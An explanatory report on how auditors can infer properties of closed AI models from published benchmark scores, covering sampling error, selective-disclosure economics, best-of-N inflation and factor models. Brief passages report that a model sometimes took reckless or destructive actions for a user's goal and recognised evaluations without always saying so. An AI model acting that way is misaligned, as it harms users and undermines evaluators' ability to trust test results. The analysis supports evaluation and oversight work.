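# What Outside Auditors Can Infer About Closed AI Models from Public Scores Alone

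## Published scores and what an outsider wants to learn from them

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of test scores. A closed model is one whose weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) are private, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's product or interface. For such a model, the table is often the main hard evidence the public gets. Regulators, researchers and customers use it to draw conclusions about things it does not list, such as how able the model is in general, how large it is and whether it could help someone build a weapon. Score-only inference means drawing such conclusions from published results, without querying the model or seeing inside it.

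Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. European law already relies on them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists the provisions of the EU AI Act that involve benchmarks, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It also collects about 100 critical studies of benchmarking, whose complaints range from poorly documented datasets to the gaming of results.

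### One score, from question to release table

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the GPQA Diamond benchmark. The score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its sister product, Claude Fable 5. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release. An outsider can see only some of the steps that produced the score.

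The questions are the most visible part, since anyone can look them up. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions that specialists answer correctly and most other people do not. Because the questions are public, they may also be in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, and a reader of the card cannot check whether they are.

Next the developer decides which version of the model to test. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training. It also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Fable 5, for the general public, comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects and keep the main model from answering them. Mythos 5 goes to a small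 number of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. The 94.1% score belongs to Mythos 5, and outsiders know this only because Anthropic states it.

The tester then needs a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run the benchmark on the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and found that the wording of the instructions differs in each. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is, range from 0 to 1. Anthropic's entry for GPQA Diamond gives the number of questions and runs but not the wording, the temperature or how long the model could reason. The omission probably matters little on this test, since Epoch AI finds that developers' reported scores match independent runs. Harness choices matter far more on tests in which a model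 works as an agent with tools.

Elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get the model's best performance, is closely tied to the harness. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% working alone and 93.3% when several copies shared the work. Both scores are correct, but someone who sees only the first cannot tell how much it would have risen with more effort from the tester.

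Software must also turn each reply into a score. On its benchmarking site, Epoch AI gives no points for a GPQA Diamond reply that lacks the required "Answer:" and letter, so a model that formats badly can score below random guessing. Refusals are harder to score. The newsletter article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* compares two GPQA Diamond scores that Vals AI, an independent testing company, published for Fable 5. The score was 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. So about 38 of the 93 points came from Opus 4.8.

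Finally, Anthropic reported the mean of five runs. Its scores for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own reports or from public leaderboards, so one row of a table can mix scores from different harnesses. Anthropic also decides which benchmarks to include. In June it described GPQA Diamond as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the ceiling for the test to separate them, and announced that it would stop reporting it. The September card has no entry for it. Epoch AI also considers the test saturated, but Anthropic alone made the decision to stop reporting it, and anyone who was tracking its models on that test has lost the series.

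### Five things an outsider may want to know

Readers of a score usually want to learn about some property it might reveal, rather than about the 198 questions themselves. Five such properties come up often.

| Property | What it depends on | What 94.1% on GPQA Diamond contributes |
|---|---|---|
| General ability: how well the model does over many tasks, including ones without published scores | The weights, given good elicitation | Some evidence, though the test has little room left at the top |
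| Size and training compute: how many weights the model has and how much calculation went into training it | The developer's design and budget | An indirect hint, by way of other models whose size is known |
| Dangerous capabilities: for example, skill at attacking computers or helping to make biological weapons | The weights, given good elicitation | A weak hint, since scientific knowledge is one ingredient |
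| Propensities: what the model tends to do, whatever it is able to do | The weights and the circumstances | Nothing directly |
| Strength of safeguards: how hard it is to get forbidden help out of the product | Training, classifiers and monitoring around the model | Nothing directly |

The first and third rows concern capability, meaning what a model can do when someone elicits it well. Scores on many capability tests rise and fall together, so a single science score is some evidence of general ability. It is weaker evidence of a specific danger. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could help with making known chemical or biological weapons but did not cross its threshold for novel ones, and it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It based the assessment on separate biological and chemical evaluations, some with human participants. A multiple-choice science score could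 not have supported that assessment, because two models with the same score might differ greatly in their ability to, for example, spot what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

Propensity, or how a model tends to act, is separate from what GPQA Diamond measures. In its behavioural tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. A model with the same GPQA Diamond score could do this often or never, because knowing the answer to a chemistry question doesn't constrain what the model does with someone's files. Developers also publish results from tests of propensity, but these can be hard to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 recognised it was being tested at significant rates and did not always mention this in its written reasoning.

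Safeguards show most plainly that the properties can vary independently. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but very different safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer models. Evidence about how well safeguards work comes from people attacking them. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 reported that more than 1,000 hours of attempts in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past the safeguards on request after request), while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Vals AI's 55.56%, a capability benchmark score, does reflect how many ordinary science questions the classifiers blocked, but it provides no evidence of how well they would hold up against a determined attacker.

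### The ladder of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends heavily on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual distinctions. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs of their choice and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes) and the ability to train the model further. The fourth category, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

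The first three categories are cumulative, with each level including the one below. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes explicit that outside-the-box access is separate from these levels. Someone who holds only published scores lacks even the first level of access, because they cannot send the model questions. They have only a small part of the outside-the-box information, the internal findings the developer chose to release. Casper and colleagues rate summary documents of this type as less informative than full records of training and testing.

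An auditor who can query a model chooses the questions and can follow up on strange answers. This can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out, since no finite set of queries covers all possible inputs. White-box access allows stronger searches, because the auditor can compute which inputs are most likely to break the model, or train it a little further to see whether a supposedly removed ability comes back. Internal documents let an auditor trace a problem to the data or decision behind it. Someone who has only the published scores can do none of these things and must rely on questions the developer picked.

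Outsiders' access varies by product. Anyone willing to pay could query Fable 5, though the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's terms would have let the company keep the secret test questions for 30 days. Mythos 5 was not on public sale, so independent testers without special permission had only Anthropic's numbers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates models before release, had query access to Mythos 5.2 and some information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Even with query access, METR based this conclusion mainly on one task and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. For the broader question of how far AI already automates research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a later assessment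 that drew on much more internal material.

Proposals for regulated access would give evaluators more than published scores. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels meant to match "appropriate" access under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and even the lowest includes black-box access and minimal information about the model. Developers still largely decide whether an evaluator gets that much.

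### Sampling error and construct validity

Suppose a developer hid nothing about how it produced a score. The score would still carry sampling error. The 198 questions of GPQA Diamond stand in for a much larger pool that somebody could have written, and a different 198 from that pool would have given a somewhat different result. For questions marked simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole pool, as

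√( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. A score of 90% on GPQA Diamond gives √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), which is about 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 86% to 94%.

If a rival model scores 91%, it has answered two more questions correctly. The standard error of the gap between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is about 2.9 points. The 95% interval for the rival's lead is therefore roughly −5 to +7 points. A one-point lead doesn't show which model is better; the gap would have to reach about six points for chance to be an implausible explanation.

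Miller recommends a more precise comparison, based on the difference between the two models' results on each question. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the gap between their scores falls to about 2.1 points, which is still more than twice a one-point lead. An outsider usually cannot make this calculation, because it requires each model's result on every question and release tables give only totals.

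Averaging five runs smooths out the model's own inconsistency but doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from using the same limited set of questions each time. For Mythos 5's 94.1%, treating all 990 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, while treating the sample as 198 answers gives 1.7. The right value lies somewhere between, and calculating it requires question-level results. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, even that spread was not statistically significant.

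More questions would shrink this error, but they wouldn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model can score very well on them and still struggle with the same kind of problem when the numbers are larger. Its score is therefore an accurate record of how it did on the AIME but a questionable measure of its mathematical ability.

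The difficulty is general because a capability, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same capability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should separate that capability from others (discriminant validity). Benchmark designers often skip such work. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

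### When an inference is reliable

A regulator can rely on an inference from scores if someone has tested it on models for which the correct answer was already known, and if it would still hold when the developer chooses what to publish.

The first condition is ordinary good practice, but it is easier to meet for some properties than others. For size, open-weight models provide the true values, since anyone can count their weights. For general ability, a researcher can hide some known scores and see whether the method recovers them. For propensities, it is much less clear what the true value would be or who could establish it.

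Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, show what such a test looks like and why the second condition has to be separate. They trained 1,650 small classifiers to treat two groups more or less unequally, so they knew the true gap in each case and could measure the error in simulated auditors' estimates. Extra queries and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access to the model did. In a second experiment, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and access to the model's internals was decisive. Neither experiment used published benchmark scores, and the models were tiny, so the results do not carry over directly. Goyal and colleagues also note that a better method might succeed where theirs did badly. Still, the contrast between the experiments is a reason not to assume that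 a method that works on honest reports will also work on strategic ones.

A developer can defeat a score-only method while publishing only true numbers, by choosing the model version, the harness, the number of runs and which results to include in the table. Suppose a researcher shows that three benchmarks accurately predict hacking skill across a hundred open models. That method meets the first condition. It fails the second if a developer can leave out a worrying result on one of the three and readers cannot tell that omission from a routine decision to retire an old test.

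## What selection and silence do to published scores in theory

Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others depending on how they came out. A developer that leaves a bad result out of its table takes a risk, because readers may notice the gap and assume the worst. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion alone is enough to bring about full disclosure. Those conditions hold only in part for AI, so selective reporting can still mislead outsiders. Some simple theoretical models show how much readers lose when the conditions fail.

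### Why silence can give a bad result away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that holds anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but cannot lie. Suppose the seller promises at least six apples. A seller with seven would have promised seven and got a better price, so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. If the seller promises nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty.

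Economists call this unravelling, because developers stop concealing their scores in order, from the highest down. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, shows the steps with students' grades, and the same reasoning applies to test scores. Say that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and only developers with more than 80 publish. The silent ones then average 40, so any developer with a score between 40 and 80 looks better by publishing. Once they all publish, the silent ones average 20, so those between 20 and 40 have a reason to publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

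The argument rests on five premises:

1. The developer has run the test, and readers know it.
2. The developer can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because someone could check the result.
3. Publishing costs nothing.
4. Everyone agrees which results are better, and the developer wants readers to think its own result is as good as possible.
5. Readers assume the worst that fits what the developer has published, and the developer knows this.

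Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them. He notes that the argument relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify each piece of data and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A release table with a limited number of rows may work the same way, provided readers know how many results the developer had to choose from.

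Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing. But he advised "extreme caution" about that conclusion, because the result fails once disclosure has a cost.

### When the developer may not have run the test

Company managers often withhold forecasts that would move the share price, even when releasing them would not affect the business itself. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers an explanation. In his model, investors cannot be sure that a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. A developer can hide a bad score in the same way if readers think it may never have run the test.

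The model gives an exact cut-off below which the developer stays silent. Let scores be spread evenly from 0 to 100, let u be the chance that the developer did not run the test, and let T be the cut-off. Silence can come about in two ways. With probability u there is no score, and the reader's best guess is the overall average of 50. With probability (1 − u) × T/100 the developer ran the test, scored below T and withheld the result, and such scores average T/2. The expected score given silence is the weighted average of the two:

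E(score | silence) = [ 50u + (1 − u)(T/100)(T/2) ] / [ u + (1 − u)(T/100) ].

A developer publishes if its score is higher than readers would guess from silence. At the cut-off it gains nothing either way, so T must equal the expected score given silence. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(1 − u)(T/100)² + 2u(T/100) − u = 0,

and the positive solution is T = 100√u / (1 + √u).

| Chance that the developer ran the test | It withholds scores below | Share of silences that hide a score | Average published score |
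|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% | 71 |
| 90% | 24 | 68% | 62 |
| 99% | 9 | 90% | 55 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 50 |

The true average is 50 in every row, so someone who averages only the published scores gets an estimate that is 21 points too high in the first row and 5 too high in the third. A reader who understands the model avoids this error on average, but still can't tell whether a particular silent developer never ran the test or is hiding a result. When the chance is 50%, that reader estimates 41 for every silent developer, although those that never ran the test would have averaged 50 and those hiding a result average about 21.

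*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. A manager may then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors fear, which suggests that the manager had it all along. Similarly, an AI developer might answer a poor independent result by publishing a slightly better internal one from before the model's release.

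In Dye's model, the developer has at most one score to hide, but a real developer may have run dozens of tests. Milgrom suggested treating the number of results as random and unverifiable. He did not pursue the idea, but later papers have. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender who can prove each result but cannot prove that there are no others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) covers a case in which everyone sees the first experiment and the sender may then run more, up to a limit that only the sender knows. This resembles a model release in which a few standard benchmarks are expected and the rest are optional.

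### Gaps in the Indian record

Agarwal and Jain (2026) encountered this ambiguity in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, which compares Indian models with foreign ones. In August 2026 they looked for public scores in eight areas. They found none for any Indian model they surveyed in cybersecurity, image understanding, video understanding or scientific research. They write that a missing score could mean the developer did not run the test, ran it and kept the result private, or had a model to which the test did not apply. The last explanation fits video, because the Indian model in question generates video and the tests measure how well a model understands it. For the other three areas, public information is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

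Dye's formula can't settle it either, because nobody outside the developer knows u. If there was a 10% chance that a developer had run a cybersecurity test, silence would lower a reader's estimate of the score only from 50 to 49. If the chance was 90%, the estimate would fall to 24.

Agarwal and Jain's tables also have gaps that probably don't hide poor results. The leading developers in their survey published no scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics that are now saturated, so their models would probably score high on both. Claude Opus 5 had the survey's best score on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, 79.2%, but Anthropic published no results for it on three other programming benchmarks. Some developers also publish poor results. The Indian company Sarvam AI reported 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Inkling,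 a foreign model that the study classed as comparable in size, scored 46.0%.

Smith says that managers, too, disclose bad news more often than these models predict, and suggests reputation and fear of lawsuits as reasons. So the cut-offs are better read as a measure of how much a developer could hide than as a forecast of how much it will.

### The best of several attempts

A developer can also mislead readers with a score it does publish. Suppose it trains ten variants of a model, tests each one and reports only the highest score, a practice called best-of-N selection. Even if all ten variants are equally good, the highest score will usually overstate their ability, because it belongs to whichever variant was luckiest on the test.

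If the N scores are independent and normally distributed around the same mean μ, with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is

E(max) = μ + c(N) × σ, where c(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The integral covers every value x that the best attempt could take and weights each by the chance that the other N − 1 attempts fall below it. The constant c(N) is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. Most of the gain comes from the early attempts, so a developer doesn't need hundreds to benefit.

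A 90% score on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2.1 points. The best score among ten equally good variants would therefore be about 3.3 points too high on average if their errors were independent. The actual excess is somewhat smaller because all ten variants answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all their scores, and choosing the highest score doesn't add to that shared error. If the scores correlate at 0.5, the excess falls to about 2.3 points.

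When the variants truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck varies the scores independently by the same amount. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 2.8, and the best of ten is about 4.4 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck. A developer that releases the winning variant has found a better model, though the score overstates how much better. If it releases a different variant, customers get none of the improvement. The winning score exaggerates less when the true differences are larger relative to luck.

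Leaderboards produce the same bias without anyone hiding anything, because sorting many entries by score puts lucky ones at the top. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this bias on SWE-bench Verified, which then had 173 entries and 500 programming tasks. They drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling the result, they estimated an inflation of 0.9 points for the two tied leaders. Correcting for this lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation at the top ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

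The correction requires every model's result on every task. It can't account for variants that a developer tested but never submitted, a practice researchers have documented on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. To correct for those, a reader would need to know how many there were, how much their scores varied and how much of that variation reflected real differences between the variants. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a test with four times as many tasks would halve it.

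### What missing scores leave open

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. Data are missing at random if their absence does not depend on the unseen values once the analyst accounts for the observed data. A developer that drops every benchmark more than two years old, whatever its model scored, leaves gaps of this type. If the absence still depends on the unseen values, the data are missing not at random, as when Dye's developer withholds scores because they are low. The same is true when a developer retires a test because its new model scored close to 100%, although ignoring that gap would lead an auditor to underestimate the model rather than overestimate it.

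An analyst can fill gaps of the first type from the visible scores, but filling gaps of the second type this way gives biased answers. The analyst can't tell from the published scores alone which type a gap is.

A regulator can work out the best and worst cases instead of guessing the missing scores, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. Suppose the regulator cares about a model's average over eight tests, each scored from 0 to 100, and the developer has published five scores: 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. These add up to 400 and average 80. If the three missing scores are all zero, the eight-test average is 400/8 = 50. If all three are 100, it is 700/8 = 87.5. Without further assumptions, the regulator can say only that the average is between 50 and 87.5. The width of this range is the share of tests missing, three eighths, multiplied by the 100-point scale.

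Each added assumption narrows the range, and each could be wrong.

| Assumption about the three missing scores | Eight-test average |
|---|---|
| None | 50 to 87.5 |
| At least 25 each, the guessing rate with four answer options | 59.4 to 87.5 |
| No higher than the lowest published score, 70 | 50 to 76.3 |
| Both of the above | 59.4 to 76.3 |
| Within 10 points of the previous model's scores on those tests, which averaged 65 | 70.6 to 78.1 |
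| The same average as the published scores | 80 |
| Dye's model, 50% chance that the developer ran each missing test | about 66 expected |
| Dye's model, 90% chance | about 59 expected |
| Complete unravelling | 50 |

Refusals and badly formatted answers can push a score below the guessing rate, so that rate is not a safe minimum. Milgrom's buyer with little time would assume the upper limit of 70, which fails if the developer dropped a test because its scores had become too high. The previous model's scores narrow the range most, though a new model's scores can differ from them by more than 10 points.

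The last four rows each give a single estimate, ranging from 50 to 80 for the same five published scores. The two estimates from Dye's model assume that every missing score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, which is unrealistic for an AI model that averages 80 on its published scores. Even so, the range shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's view of the developer's motives.

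All of these ranges depend on knowing that there were eight tests. A regulator that names the eight in advance knows this, but an outsider trying to judge everything a developer ran would need something like a rule requiring the developer to list its tests.

### How well the premises fit AI

Publishing a result can be costly, especially a result about risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that capability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the developer to lawsuits. Smith presents a model by the accountant Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs the equivalent of c points, the developer withholds every score below 2c. With a cost of 10 points, the developer withholds scores below 20, even when everyone knows that it ran the test. The cost of running a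 test has a different effect, because the developer pays it before seeing the result. If a test is expensive, it is more believable that the developer never ran it, which raises u in Dye's model and makes bad results easier to hide.

Readers may also fail to treat a missing score as a bad sign. Suppose everyone knows that the developer ran a test, but half of the readers don't ask why the score is missing and go on assuming 50. If the developer cares about the average opinion, it will withhold anything below 33. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people read AI disclosures. Participants could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems of varying quality. When they saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided most of the bad systems, though less successfully when bad systems were common. Participants who saw both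 figures still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they did about 20% worse than if they had always delegated. The experiment suggests that people make imperfect use of the information they have, but it doesn't test whether they treat a seller's silence as bad news, because the researchers decided what participants saw.

Developers can have security reasons for silence that are unrelated to embarrassment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists exposing vulnerabilities and trade secrets among the standard objections to transparency. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers may omit sample questions from chemical and biological tests for fear of revealing something dangerous, and recommends giving the full details to an independent third party instead.

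A high score for hacking may impress customers but alarm regulators, so it isn't clear whether it counts as good news for the developer. Smith cites a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news can provoke an outsider into doing something that harms the firm, so the firm may disclose only middling results. If an AI developer behaved this way, a missing hacking score could be very low or very high, and a reader who assumed it was low would overlook the possibility that the model is very good at hacking.

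Unravelling also requires that readers can rank the results they see. As Agarwal and Jain note, developers sometimes use the same benchmark name for tests run with different harnesses, and scores from different versions of the programming test Terminal-Bench are not comparable. A developer that tries several harnesses and publishes the best score is also practising best-of-N selection, although part of the gain may reflect better elicitation. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes that leaderboards group entries by harness, so that readers can see which scores they can fairly compare. It adds that disclosing all of a test's settings doesn't make it a good test.

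Finally, readers can be suspicious of a missing score only if they know which score to look for. Grossman accepted that mandatory disclosure might help when a product is so complicated that buyers don't know what to ask, and gave the example of a house, which can have many possible defects. If a developer discovers a new and dangerous ability in its model, and no public benchmark tests for it, the release table will have no visible gap.

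## Statistical studies that reduce many scores to a few factors

A skill that no benchmark covers might still be predictable from existing benchmarks, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. (The accompanying notes on method swap the two figures, apparently by mistake.) When scores are this closely correlated, a table of thirty may hold only a few independent pieces of information, which statisticians have several ways of extracting.

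### From a table to a few numbers

Analysts start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. For the first two methods below, they usually rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores don't dominate the results.

Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise the analyst could make the sum vary more just by scaling up every weight. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. To place a model on a component, the analyst multiplies the model's scores by that component's weights and adds the results. If two or three components account for most of the variance in the table,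 the analyst keeps only those, and each model then has two or three numbers instead of thirty.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from. Each score is a mixture of a few unobserved quantities, called latent factors, plus an error that belongs to that test alone:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is a model's list of scores and f is its position on each factor. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test is linked to each factor, and e is the list of test-specific errors. The analyst chooses the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. With one factor, a test with a loading of 0.8 shares 0.8², or 64%, of its variance with the factor. The other 36% is specific to the test and may come from confusing wording, an odd answer format, or a real skill that none of the other tests requires.

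*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that PCA is equivalent to the same equation with e set to zero, so test-specific variation ends up in the components. Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. The first component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 67%, of the variance, while a single factor accounts for 50%. The extra 17 points are test-specific variation. With thirty such tests, the component's share falls to 52% because the test-specific variation largely cancels out. A share of variance from PCA on a table with few tests is therefore not comparable with one from factor analysis.

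With several factors, the analyst also has to decide how many to keep and what to call them. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, with names such as "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning". They do not claim that eight is the only right number. The scores also don't determine the direction of the factors, because an analyst can rotate the axes and get different factors that fit the table equally well. A factor's name describes the tests that load on it most heavily, and another analyst could reasonably choose a different name.

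Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational and psychological testing, puts the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on one scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)]),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, β the question's difficulty and c the chance of guessing correctly. The slope α measures how sharply the question separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above. The curve is S-shaped. Weak models score near the guessing rate, strong ones score near 100%, and ability makes the most difference in between. PCA and ordinary factor analysis use straight lines, which fit badly near both ends.

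### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a simplified version of this curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

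C_m is the model's ability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits all these values at once to bring expected scores as close as possible to actual scores.

Someone who knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope can turn the formula round and get an ability from a single published score s:

C = D + (1/α) × ln( s / (1 − s) ).

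Claude Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond. The logarithm for that score is 2.77, which puts the model's ability 2.77/α units above the test's difficulty. Treating the score as based on 198 answers gives a 95% interval of about 90.8% to 97.4%, which corresponds to logarithms from 2.29 to 3.62. At a score of 50%, the same error of 3.3 points either way would give a range of logarithms only a fifth as wide. A saturated test therefore gives little information about ability, even when the score itself is accurate. The ECI's basic formula also has no guessing rate. Including GPQA Diamond's 25% rate lowers Claude Mythos 5's logarithm from 2.77 to 2.46, and would lower it far more for a model that scored 30%, from −0.85 to −2.64.

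The inversion works only because other models' scores have already fixed the test's difficulty and slope. Scores from models that took two tests also put those tests on the same scale. Suppose both slopes are 1 and an older model scored 90% on an old test and 30% on a new one. Its ability is 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and 0.8 below the new one's, so the new test is about 3 units harder. A newer model that took only the new test and scored 70% must then be about 3.9 units above the old test's difficulty. The formula predicts that it would score 98% on the old test.

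If no model had taken both tests, nothing would connect them, and either scale could shift up or down without worsening the fit. The scale as a whole can also shift this way, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65. The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year.

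The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of it was empty. The fit skips the empty cells, so selective reporting can bias it. Suppose a model's true ability implies a score of 50% on each of eight tests, but it scores 60% on four and 40% on the other four. If the developer publishes only the four higher scores, and the slopes are 1, the estimated ability is about 0.4 units too high, which is roughly nine months of progress at the frontier's pace.

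### One factor, three factors or half the variance

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reports the best-known finding of a single factor, based on 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. One factor accounted for 85% of the variance in scores, and a second added less than two percentage points. To check whether the result depended on the choice of tests, Ilić repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests and estimated the factor from each. The two estimates correlated at 0.99 on average.

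A later version, written with Gignac, used 591 models and 12 tests, and the general factor's share fell to 66%. The two researchers had expected to find four narrower abilities below the general one, as in a theory of human intelligence, but that structure didn't fit. They settled on the general factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading. The tests still correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human intelligence tests.

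Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (the raw prediction of the next piece of text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% together before rounding. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples also gave three factors. This result disagrees with Ilić less than it appears to, because the factors correlate with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them. But the three factors respond differently to training. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling.

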